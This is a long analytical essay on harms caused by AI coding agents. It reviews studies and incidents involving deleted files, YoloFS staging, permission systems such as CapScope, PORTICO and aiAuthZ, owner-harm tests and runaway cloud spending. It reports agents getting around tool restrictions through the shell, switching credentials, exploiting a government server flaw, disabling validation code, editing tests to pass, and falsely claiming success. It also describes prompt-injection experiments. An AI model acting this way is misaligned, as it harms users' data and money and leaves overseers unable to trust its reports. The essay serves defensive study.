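Most developers rely on Git, which is very good at undoing committed changes. But it keeps the history in an ordinary folder inside the project, .git, which an agent can delete like any other. In the junction case, Git's index survived while the stored contents of the files did not, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

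An agent can also destroy work with Git commands that work as intended. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's tracked files to an earlier commit and discards later changes. One user lost two days of uncommitted work when an agent ran it. Another agent deleted three days of changes that the developer had stashed (set aside for later), although its written instructions prohibited the command it used.

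### The SOSP study

The last two cases come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the first systematic study of such accidents. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Zhong, Liao and colleagues presented it at SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference. The study covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub issues. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 demonstrate a working attack. The remaining 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm, so the figures on damage come from the other 207.

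Agents overwrote files in 44% of the cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The overwriting included cutting files to zero length, replacing source code with placeholder stubs and replacing real data with invented data. Overwriting can be harder to notice than deletion because the file is still there under the same name. One agent reported fixing all 15 faults it was working on, but it had made up data and left the document worse than before.

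In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. Limiting an agent to its project folder would therefore address a large share of the damage but leave more than half of it.

Among the reports that make clear what the user could recover, 40% describe a permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial). Recovery took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%, often requiring only a single Git command. Where the report describes the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what it had done in 11%.

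Zhong and colleagues trace causes to the model, the harness and the user, and many reports involve more than one.

The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports. Most often it took an action that didn't match the request, such as deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 56 reports it failed to follow explicit instructions, sometimes because the harness had dropped them while shortening a long session. Prompt injection appears in only 21 reports, about 7%, so a defence built solely against attackers would miss most of these accidents.

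The harness contributed to 218 of the reported cases, more than the model did. A harness can check the path each time the agent uses a built-in file tool, but it can't do this for a program started from the shell. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on a built-in tool. Filters that look for forbidden commands also work poorly because there are so many ways to delete a file. For example, an agent blocked from using rm can delete the same file with a line of Python.

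In most of the 105 reports, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do to the files.

These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to delete somebody's files, because the study has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The sample also overrepresents serious incidents, since developers seldom write publicly about a file they restored in ten seconds. The 40% is therefore probably too high for file accidents in general. Unnoticed damage is missing from the sample unless a security researcher found it. The 49 demonstrated attacks came from people looking for weaknesses, so they may inflate the share of leaks.

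The study also can't be used to rank products. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference may reflect how many people use each and where they complain. The researchers labelled only 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. I would trust the broad pattern, that accidental writes and deletions are common in public reports and often permanent, more than any single percentage.

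### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the protection belongs in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. Every command has to go through it, whether the command is rm, a Python script or a program that nobody has examined. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the real files on a Linux machine.

YoloFS stages the agent's changes until the user reviews them. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS records that the path is now empty and leaves the original on the disk. The agent's later commands run as though the changes had been made to the real files. At the end, the user reviews a list of the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

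It also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If a command meant to check code style has deleted two source files, the agent can see this and restore the previous snapshot. Without the summary, the agent has only the command's printed output.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has access rules. A rule can allow access to a path, deny it, make the path read-only, or prompt the user when a program tries to open or change it. The prompt shows the path, which is easier to judge than a long shell command. The user can add rules during the session, so they don't have to foresee everything the task will need.

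To test self-correction, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, and did not tell it to look for damage. The destructive step was in a short readable script in some projects and in a compiled program with no source code in others. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The changes in all three were still waiting for the user's review, so the real files were intact in all 11 projects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and stopped to ask in one.

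The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a folder. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, by running commands in a sandbox and asking the user only when a command had to leave it. YoloFS therefore required less user input than most of its rivals, but no less than Codex.

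These results are promising, but the test conditions were easy. The 11 projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. In a real build that changes thousands of files, both the agent and the user could overlook the one that matters, and the list of changes doesn't help a user who commits without reading it. YoloFS also runs only on Linux. The December deletion happened on a Mac and the other two on Windows, so it couldn't have been installed on any of those machines. Still, staging gives users a chance to reverse the deletion of local files before it becomes permanent, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for storage volumes.

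### Files that a server also holds

Some of the files on a laptop have a second copy elsewhere, and here a service can do something after all.

Suppose the tax papers are in a folder that a program such as Dropbox or OneDrive syncs with a server. If the agent deletes them from the laptop, the sync program soon sends a request to delete the server's copies too. The service could refuse, but the files on the laptop would already be gone. Refusing would also break the product, because users often delete files from synced folders and expect them to disappear everywhere. The service can instead accept the deletion and keep the old copies for a month or so. It also needs to keep earlier versions of files. Otherwise, if an agent fills a spreadsheet with invented numbers, syncing will replace the good copy with the bad one on the server and any other synced devices. Some sync programs also leave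 only a placeholder for a file on the laptop, which creates a separate danger.

Pushed commits are safer because Git doesn't automatically send deletions to the code host. If the agent deletes the whole project, including .git, the host receives no request and still has every commit the developer pushed, so the developer can download the project again. Unpushed work has no copy there. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted a project's .git folder and more than 76 unpushed commits with it.

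If the agent has a credential for the second copy, it may be able to damage that too. The token on the example laptop can push to feature branches, so the agent could overwrite one with an older or emptier version unless the code host forbids it. The company can prevent this with a server-side limit that rejects attempts to rewrite history on any branch, not just the main one. This limit can't protect the files on the laptop, but it can preserve a copy to restore them from.

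### What the example laptop would lose

A backup limits how much work the developer can lose to a deletion, but doesn't make a deletion less likely. If the backup program saves a copy every T hours, the developer loses the work done since the last copy, which is at most T hours' worth, and averages T/2 hours' worth if a deletion is equally likely at any moment.

In the laptop example, the developer starts work at 9:00 each day and last pushed code on Monday evening. At 16:40 on Thursday, the agent deletes the home directory.

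| | Hourly backup, last at 16:00 | Nightly backup, last at midnight | No backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and tax papers | Only those added since 16:00 | Only those added on Thursday | All of them |
| Code for the current task | 40 minutes' work | Thursday's work | Everything since Monday's push, nearly three days' work |
| Work that exists nowhere else | 40 minutes' work | Thursday's work | All of it, however old |
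| Local test database | 40 minutes' changes | Thursday's changes | All of it |
| Keys and settings | Only changes since 16:00 | Only Thursday's changes | All of them, to be replaced by hand |

Going from no backup to a nightly one matters far more than going from nightly to hourly. With a nightly backup, a developer who would have lost every photograph loses at most a day's changes. Hourly backups reduce the average loss from about half a working day to half an hour, which is worthwhile for a developer whose agents run all day. Guillemot lost a week's work, and an hourly backup would have limited the loss to an hour at most.

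The table assumes a working backup, but backups can fail. The agent can reach a backup disk that stays plugged in just as it can reach any other folder, so a command aimed at the wrong drive can erase it. The copies are safer on a service that lets the laptop add new ones but not remove old ones, which is again a server-side limit. Copying a database file while another program is writing to it may also produce a backup that won't open.

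The backup must also keep old copies for longer than the damage goes unnoticed. In the study, 83% of users whose awareness was clear from the report noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out only later. If an agent corrupts a file on the first of the month and the developer opens it on the twentieth, a backup program that keeps copies for two weeks has only corrupted ones left.

Restoring takes time, too. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a download of 700 GB needs more than 15 hours.

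## Permitted actions that still do harm

An agent can do harm by doing its proper job badly, even if it leaks and deletes nothing. It may repair the billing code but introduce a worse fault, or pay the right supplier the wrong amount. The service that receives the request checks the credential's permissions and correctly allows the action. Harm from such an action is called in-scope harm.

### When a permission is too broad

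Server-side limits can prevent harm that comes from a permission the task doesn't require. The test is whether the developer would need the same permission for the same task. The PocketOS agent's task didn't require it to delete production volumes, so a narrower token would have prevented the loss and still let the agent do its task. But repairing billing code requires permission to change it, and an agent with that permission can also break the code.

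Let N(t) be the smallest set of permissions that would let a competent developer complete task t. Harm from a request is in scope if the permission that allowed the request is in N(t).

Whether a harm is in scope depends on how finely a service divides its permissions. If a code host can only grant write access to a whole repository, any bad commit to that repository is in scope for a repair there. If it can grant write access to one folder at a time, a bad commit to some other folder is out of scope, because the developer could have done the repair without access to that folder. Finer permissions can therefore remove some in-scope harm, though it is less clear how much.

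### Five hard cases

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of failures that users reported on GitHub, describes a developer who asked an agent to resolve mismatched data types. The agent instead commented out the validation code that was causing the errors and left notes to finish the job later. The study classifies the disabled code as security logic and rates the incident 3 on a severity scale of 1 to 5. This harm is in scope because the repair required permission to edit that code.

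An agent can also make failing tests pass by editing them. Whether access limits can prevent this depends on the task. A developer who is correcting a rounding error can usually leave the tests alone, so the company could make them read-only for that job. A developer who changes what a function is supposed to return has to rewrite its tests, so an agent given that task can weaken them. Even when the tests are locked, an agent can cheat by writing code that gives the right answer only for the inputs in the tests.

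In the third case, an AI agent reportedly transferred $441,000 from a wallet after getting the amount wrong. An agent that makes payments needs permission to pay, but seldom that much. If its usual payments were small, its permission was too broad because the wallet had no limit. A limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer. It would still have allowed the agent to send $400 instead of $40, and that mistake is within the scope of this report.

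An assistant running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, reportedly deleted more than 200 emails after losing an instruction from its user. If the user wanted just suggestions about what to delete, the assistant needed only permission to read mail. If the user wanted it to delete messages after they had approved the list, it also needed permission to delete, so the harm is in scope for this report. A mail service that doesn't handle the approval can't check whether the user has given it.

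Agents may be forgetting instructions less often than before. Al Hasan and Biswas label 89 incidents "contextual forgetting", a category that also includes relying on out-of-date notes. This label made up 16 of the 99 labels they assigned to incidents from October 2025, but only 7 of the 179 they assigned to incidents from December. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer contexts may explain the decline, but they can't confirm it because the reports don't consistently give the model's version.

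The last case, an OpenAI agent's access to Australian government health systems, is out of scope. It happened on 18 June and became public in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. It reached public and non-public files, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) shows that the incident extended beyond the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

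Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare. According to the email, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without a private account or password. Although the server ran the instructions, nobody had decided to allow them. The agent had exploited a flaw in the server, and the agency could have prevented this by repairing the flaw, which is an ordinary job for server-side security.

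### The argument from finer permissions

A designer of access controls might object that in-scope harm exists only because today's permissions are crude. The wallet needed a payment limit and the tests needed a lock. With enough such refinements, the argument goes, the whole class would disappear. The argument has three premises:

1. Harmful requests differ from useful ones in some attribute.
2. The server can see that attribute.
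3. Somebody can write a rule about it before the task begins.

If all three premises are true, a company can install a rule in time that refuses every harmful request and allows every useful one. They hold for some of the cases but not others.

| Case | What separates harmful from useful | Can the server see it? | Can somebody write the rule beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled validation | Whether the program still rejects bad input | It has the code, but not a reliable way to work out the effect | Only for files that someone knows to protect |
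| Weakened tests | Whether the tests still check the intended behaviour | It can see that they changed, but not whether they should have | Yes, if the task doesn't involve changing tests |
| Wrong payment | The amount the user intended | Only if the user's order reaches it separately | A limit, yes. The exact amount only if someone already knows it |
| Deleted emails | Whether the user approved | Only if the approval goes through the mail service | Yes, by holding deletions until the user approves them |
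| Government portals | Whether the caller may run instructions on the server | Yes | Yes |

Harmful and useful requests differ in their results, but a rule can't separate them if they look the same to the service, as with the sound and faulty billing repairs pushed to the same branch. A bank receives the same request for $400 whether the user ordered that payment or the agent misread an order for $40. Zhang and Jiang (2026) observe in *Owner-Harm* that a payment to a given account can look like a legitimate banking action and become harmful only in relation to the user's task and what the owner has authorised.

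For payments, a company could close this gap by sending the user's order to the bank separately, so the bank could compare the payee and amount with those in the agent's request. But an order to "repair the billing screen" has no payee or amount to compare, so this solution does not work for most programming tasks.

The text of a commit contains all the information the server needs to identify a harmful change, but working out what that text will do is difficult. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Tests and reviewers can still catch many bad commits because they don't have to be right about every program, but Al Hasan and Biswas report that many severe incidents produced neither a syntax error nor a failing test.

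The premise about writing rules in advance is the hardest to satisfy. In another incident from the study, a developer asked an agent to update a live service by adding code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent also added a library that didn't work on the service's platform, which crashed production. A code host could have enforced part of the developer's rule by refusing changes to the configuration file, but it would still have accepted the library, because adding code was the task.

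Developers also don't always know in advance what a task will require. Someone starting on a bug, for example, may not know which file contains it. If the rule is too narrow, the agent can't fix the bug, but if the rule covers every likely file, the agent can damage all of them.

### CapScope

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that tries to solve this by deriving permissions from the task. CapScope runs on the agent's host as part of the harness.

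1. Before the agent reads any project file, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed ceiling on what the agents can do. Text that they read later cannot raise it.
3. When the main agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives only the permissions for that part.
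4. The harness checks each tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to change the signing key, the secret the program uses to make login tokens. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins.

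The key is in an ordinary source file, and the repair requires editing source files, so a single policy for the whole task would allow the change. CapScope refuses it because the sub-agent that read the message can run tests but not edit code. In effect, CapScope divides the repair into smaller tasks, including running the tests, which doesn't require permission to edit code.

The CapScope experiment used five small Python projects with one bug each, with hostile instructions planted in one of five places, such as a README file or the test output. Each combination of project and location ran three times under each of four arrangements, for 300 runs in all. With no restrictions, the agents carried out the planted action in 47 of 75 runs. A fixed list of forbidden operations only reduced this to 46, because the planted actions resembled normal project work. A single policy written for the task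 reduced it to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3.

CapScope completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions, but the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145. In two of its seven failures, the prediction had left out permission to edit the source code, so the agent couldn't make the repair. Rules written in advance can block necessary actions in this way, although it was rare here. It may be more common in larger projects, since each project tested had a single bug and the test used only one model.

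The experiment mostly measures how well CapScope removes unnecessary permissions, because none of the planted actions was part of the requested repair. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not prevent misuse of a permission it has granted. If the sub-agent that edits code disables a security check, CapScope allows the edit. It also doesn't control what a permitted command does once started, and running a project's tests runs the project's code.

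### PORTICO

An agent may need a permission for only ten minutes of a two-hour task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which grants such permissions when the agent needs them and then revokes them. Like CapScope, it works on the agent's host, between the model and its tools.

Someone must first write a contract for the task that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, when each temporary permission ends, and what is always off limits. In the paper's example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. At first it can use only the first file and its tests. It can request the second file because the contract lists it, and PORTICO then issues a temporary reference to that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the reference, and any later attempt to use it fails.

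Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with other arrangements in several sets of tests. One set had 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, each run five times. Agents broke the rules in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with a fixed list of allowed tools, and in 86% with a coarse sandbox. With PORTICO there were no violations in 85 runs, but this result partly follows from the test's design, because the contract that PORTICO enforces also defines violations.

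The results on ordinary work are better evidence of whether rules can be written in advance. In 37 coding tasks, many of which required access beyond the starting permissions, a version of PORTICO that couldn't grant more access later succeeded in only 21% of runs. The full version completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), and the fixed list completed 180 (97%). A narrow rule may therefore block most of the work unless it can be changed later.

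But somebody still has to anticipate the changes. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write, and PORTICO enforces a mistaken contract just as it enforces a correct one. In 14 further tasks on real software projects, agents completed every task without a violation under every arrangement, including full access. This shows that PORTICO can work with real code, but not that it made the agents safer there. While a temporary permission lasts, the agent can also use it to write a faulty change.

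### aiAuthZ

CapScope and PORTICO both depend on software on the agent's host to catch every tool call. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) instead has a separate machine, called the gateway, decide whether to allow each call. The agent has no credentials for the gateway and can't read or change its policy.

The gateway first identifies the user. Each message from a user carries a signature made with that user's secret key, a timestamp and a number that works only once. The gateway links the session to the user and checks every tool call against that person's role. It can also restrict file paths, web addresses, recipients, the size of writes and the rate of calls. A statement in a document that the owner has approved something has no effect because it isn't signed with the owner's key.

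Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks. The models that completed the whole test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy that forbids a tool will obviously block calls to it, but the test is useful because it shows that the protection didn't depend on which model ran behind the gateway.

A second test used the banking jobs in AgentDojo and allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the agents directed at the attacker, although no attack had succeeded without the gateway either. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary jobs completed fell from 100% to 80%. A rule written before the task is likely to have gaps like this. A list of payees also doesn't stop a payment of the wrong amount to someone on it.

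Kodathala explicitly excludes harm that an authorised owner is permitted to do, so an agent working under the owner's signature can still make any mistake the owner could make. The gateway also controls only the calls that go through it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own shell and file tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. A coding agent on a laptop normally has such tools and inherited credentials to use with them. The system can reduce this risk by keeping the secrets on the gateway, so the agent has none to use elsewhere.

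None of these systems would have stopped the agent that disabled the validation code. The agent needed permission to edit that code to fix the type errors, and each system would have granted it. A second person reviewing the change might have caught it.

### Failures in everyday use

The experiments with these systems focused on attacks and forbidden actions. Al Hasan and Biswas looked at what goes wrong when developers use coding agents normally. Their study, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026, began with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding products, including Claude Code. A vote among three language models reduced these to 789 candidates. Three people then read them and confirmed 547 failures.

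They rated 326 of the failures, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. These were the most common types:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of the session or project | 89 | 16.3% |
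| Claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |

An incident can have several labels, so the types overlap. The last type, "deception", refers to what the agent reported and does not imply that it intended to deceive.

The study doesn't show how many of the failures belong in this section. Cases where an agent got around an access control clearly don't, because the control did not permit the action. Broken instructions are harder to classify. A company can turn some instructions, such as an order to leave a certain folder alone, into permissions. In one incident, though, the user had told the agent to keep the existing architecture of a data collection system, and the agent rewrote it. A permission probably couldn't express that instruction, since the agent had to edit the same files either way.

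Fixing bugs and setting up systems account for more than 65% of the incidents. Both require permission to change things, which fits the idea that an agent does more harm when its job requires more power. But developers may use agents more often for these tasks, and the study has no count of sessions that went well. Its severity ratings are also debatable, because the top grade includes both the loss of 3,000 lines of working code and a $2,400 bill for an oversized cloud database.

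The number of incidents in which agents cheated on tests or hid errors depends heavily on the label used. The study classifies only 13 incidents as "evasive repair", where an agent hides a fault instead of correcting it, but lists "reward exploitation", which includes destructive shortcuts to make an error disappear, as a contributing cause in 122. The smaller figure may understate the problem, but the larger one requires more guesswork about why an agent acted as it did.

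False reports make in-scope harm harder to notice, and therefore harder to repair. In the incident with the live service, the agent said it had restored the configuration file when it hadn't. Besides the 86 unsupported claims, the study lists 53 incidents in which agents produced false evidence, such as invented logs, and 50 in which they confidently presented flawed or untested work as sound.

The findings broadly agree with those of Zhong and colleagues, who also found many agents disobeying instructions and destroying files when no attacker was involved. But both studies draw on public GitHub issues about some of the same products, so they may include some of the same incidents.

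### Harms that safety tests miss

A company might hope to find such failures by testing an agent before using it. Many safety tests ask whether an agent will help a criminal harm somebody else. Zhang and Jiang argue that this misses harm to the agent's owner, by which they mean whoever deploys the agent, gives it access and answers for its actions. An agent causes owner-harm if its actions leave the owner worse off:

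U(s′) < U(s₀)

where U is the value the owner places on a state of affairs, s₀ is the state before the agent acted and s′ the state afterwards. The definition does not mention permission, so it covers in-scope harm.

One paper divides owner-harm into eight categories and assesses how well existing tests cover each. AgentHarm tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or cybercrime. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools an agent calls, so that testers can look for dangerous behaviour without causing real damage.

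| Category | AgentHarm | ToolEmu | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking credentials | Partial | Covered | Partial |
| Exposing infrastructure, for example by loosening network rules | Missing | Partial | Missing |
| Exposing personal or confidential data | Partial | Covered | Covered |
| Leaking what only insiders should know, such as client lists or merger talks | Missing | Missing | Missing |
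| Destroying the owner's data or other assets | Partial | Covered | Partial |
| Sending data out through tools the agent may use | Missing | Partial | Partial |
| Acting under an attacker's lasting control | Missing | Partial | Partial |
| Taking important actions without required confirmation | Partial | Covered | Missing |

All three tests miss leaks of insider information. Detecting one requires knowing who counts as an insider, which differs from company to company. None of the tests fully covers leaks that use permitted tools to send data out, such as PixelLeak.

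Zhang and Jiang also found that a good test score can be misleading. Their safety filter, Nous, caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm without a false alarm. On AgentDojo's attacks, which harm the agent's owner, it caught only 4 of 27, and only one of the ten that would have caused financial harm. Many of its rules recognised dangerous shell commands, but AgentDojo's agents use tools for sending money and email.

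An ordinary language model, asked only whether each action might be harmful, scored 63% on AgentHarm and 59% on AgentDojo. Zhang and Jiang conclude that owner-harm isn't inherently harder to detect and that their rules had failed to carry over to new tools. But the comparison favors the model, because on AgentDojo they showed it a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's actual tool call. A filter in real use wouldn't have that description.

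When Nous was also given the user's goal to compare with the agent's action, detection fell from 14.8% to 8.3%. A filter evidently needs more than a copy of the user's request, but the trial doesn't show that knowing the goal is useless. The goal was only added as extra text, without a step that compared it with the action, and the trial used only 12 attacks.

The eight categories also leave out plain bad work. An agent that weakens a test to make it pass, or pays $400 instead of $40, leaves its owner worse off, which meets the definition of owner-harm. A company could therefore test for all eight categories and still miss both problems.

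## Spending and resource use that build up unnoticed

Overspending often comes from a series of ordinary requests, or from a single request whose cost keeps growing, whereas people can trace a leak, a deletion or a bad commit to the action that caused it.

Spending and resource use can build up unnoticed in three ways. An agent can spend money faster than the billing system adds it up. It can leave something running that costs a little too much every day, but not enough to trigger a warning. It can also use up an allowance that the whole company shares, such as the minutes its code host provides for running tests, leaving none for colleagues. A limit that works well for one of these problems may not help with another.

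### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent opened an issue on the network's code site, asking the administrators to register it so that it could index the network. According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the agent said its user had set a deadline of the following week, when its key for AWS (Amazon's cloud service) would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide.

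The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent decided that the scan needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then submitted its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. The network members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

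AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, but customers can't count on a reduction. Members of the network baited this agent, and Lan Tian lists wasting its AWS traffic among their efforts, so the bill may not show what an agent spends when people leave it alone. Still, AWS had no grounds to refuse any single request.

### Spending rate and delay

A cloud provider records a new machine within minutes but takes much longer to work out what the machine has cost. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. The billing data behind it may be older, since AWS only promises to refresh that data at least once a day. AWS warns that customers can therefore pass their budget threshold before any notice arrives.

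A simple bound shows how much this matters. If r is the highest rate of spending and D is the time from the start of the overspending until the charges stop, then the loss L satisfies

L ≤ r × D

The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, an average of $272 an hour. At that rate, the loss depends on what brings the spending to an end:

| What ends the spending | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
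| An automatic response to the record of the first launch | 10 minutes | $45 |
| A person who reads an alert about the launch | 1 hour | $272 |
| A budget alert after 8 hours, with an immediate response | 8 hours | $2,177 |
| A budget alert after 12 hours, with an immediate response | 12 hours | $3,266 |
| The card charge, as happened | 24 hours | $6,531 |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates, because the agent was still adding copies during the day and its spending rate would have started lower. The table also assumes that somebody switches off the machines as well as the agent. Cloud machines keep running and costing money after the program that started them has stopped. For the same reason, the expiry of the agent's key would have been a poor safeguard. Another six days at $272 an hour would have cost about $39,000, and the machines would have kept running after the key expired.

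InfoQ recommends setting alerts on the activity log instead of on spending, because a machine launch appears in the log within minutes. But the log entry doesn't include a price. If a company's developers start machines all day, an alert on every launch soon becomes noise, so someone has to decide in advance which machine types, or how many machines, are unusual.

Calls to AI models can run up charges even faster than renting machines. InfoQ also reports that a three-person agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 for a single day of calls to Claude models. Thieves had stolen the agency's keys, so the case isn't evidence of how often agents overspend. But an agent with such a key could spend at the same rate, about $580 an hour.

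The delay is partly a design choice. Snowflake, which hosts company databases, lets customers choose hourly budget updates, although its *Cost management* (2025) notes that this raises the budget's own computing cost. An hourly update would have cut the DN42 loss to a few hundred dollars if someone had been ready to act on it.

### A database that nobody needed

Al Hasan and Biswas, whose study of everyday failures appears in the previous section, describe an overspend that built up over six months. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a development database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent didn't check how much data there was, what the options cost or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month for 35 MB of data and created unnecessary duplicates of other services. The developer found out from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should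 have cost about $30.

This agent spent roughly 55 cents an hour, about a five-hundredth of the DN42 rate, but it kept spending for about 180 times as long. Late billing data added very little to the loss, since an extra day's delay cost only $13. An ordinary alert set at $20 a month would have revealed the problem within days.

Setting the alert low enough is hard. For a project with its own budget, $20 may be a sensible threshold. In a company account with a monthly bill of $50,000, an extra $400 is less than 1% of the total and looks like normal variation. Separate budgets for each project make small waste visible, but only if someone creates a budget whenever an agent creates a project.

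Azure couldn't have refused to create the database on the grounds that it was too large for its data, because every new database is empty. After a month, Azure could see that the customer was paying for far more than 35 MB of data required. It could then send advice, but it couldn't safely shrink the database without asking, because the customer might be about to fill it.

Al Hasan and Biswas found only one other case of this kind among their 547 incidents. Such waste may be rare, but the study would miss much of it anyway, because people file GitHub issues about losses they have noticed, and an overpriced database still works normally.

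Spending that goes unnoticed can add up to large sums. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), drawing on internal discussions reviewed by the Financial Times, describes a project that used a Claude model to match author information with product listings. It went 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. At an average of about $12,000 a day, even a very late alert could have prevented most of the loss. Two other Amazon projects overspent by $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon replied that these were small, isolated examples. The teams were building systems that call a model, not running a coding agent on a laptop, but the cases show that a budget gives no protection if the system can spend past it.

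### Build minutes and other shared allowances

Companies often buy a fixed amount of computing time for their developers to share. Suppose the company in the laptop example pays its code host for 3,000 build minutes a month to run automated tests. The agent is trying to fix a test that fails only on the host's machines, so it repeatedly pushes a change to its feature branch and waits for the result. Each push uses 12 build minutes, so at ten pushes an hour the agent uses up the month's minutes in 25 hours.

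If the company's settings let the host sell extra minutes automatically, the company overspends. If the host stops at the limit instead, the company pays nothing extra, but nobody else can test their code, including a colleague with an urgent security fix. Using up an API quota, a limit on how many requests a customer may send to a service in a given time, can block other people's work in the same way.

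Smaller allowances for each user would protect the colleagues but not the developer, because the agent uses the developer's token and the host counts both as one person. The company can give the agent its own token with, say, 100 minutes a day. That works as long as the agent doesn't switch to the developer's token when its own minutes run out. The PocketOS agent switched to another token when its credential failed.

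There is little evidence about agent spending and resource use that build up unnoticed. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers worked with autonomous agents in a live laboratory environment, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The problems included uncontrolled resource consumption and denial-of-service conditions. The exercise was exploratory, so it shows that agents can cause these problems but not how often they do.

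Al Hasan and Biswas count 14 incidents in which an agent exhausted computing resources. In one, the agent detected a process using 401% of a processor (just over four cores) and made the problem worse by starting more background servers. Server-side limits cannot prevent this on a developer's own computer, just as they cannot prevent local deletions.

### How an agent's own token bill grows

Running an agent also costs money, because model vendors charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness normally resends the conversation so far with each one, including earlier tool results. The customer pays for the same text each time it is sent.

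Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. Let P be the number of tokens in the first input, N the number of calls, and T the number of tokens that the harness keeps from each tool result. The first call contains P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on. Adding them up gives

total input = N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

With P = 5,000, T = 2,000 and N = 50, the first term is 250,000 and the second is 2,450,000, for a total of 2.7 million tokens. Only 103,000 of those had not been sent in an earlier call. If the task takes 100 calls instead of 50, the total rises to 10.4 million, nearly four times as much. No single call looks excessive, since each is only 2,000 tokens longer than the one before.

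Many vendors slow this growth by charging less for text they have recently processed. A harness can also limit it by shortening old results once the conversation gets long. If the harness keeps every call below 50,000 tokens, 100 calls use less than 5 million tokens, and once the shortening starts, the cost rises in proportion to the number of calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on the same tasks with the full history, with earlier tool results deleted, and with those results replaced by short summaries. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%, so shortening it saved only a modest amount in sessions of this length. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded on 10 with one vendor's model and 11 with another's, while agents with deleted results succeeded on only 2 with each.

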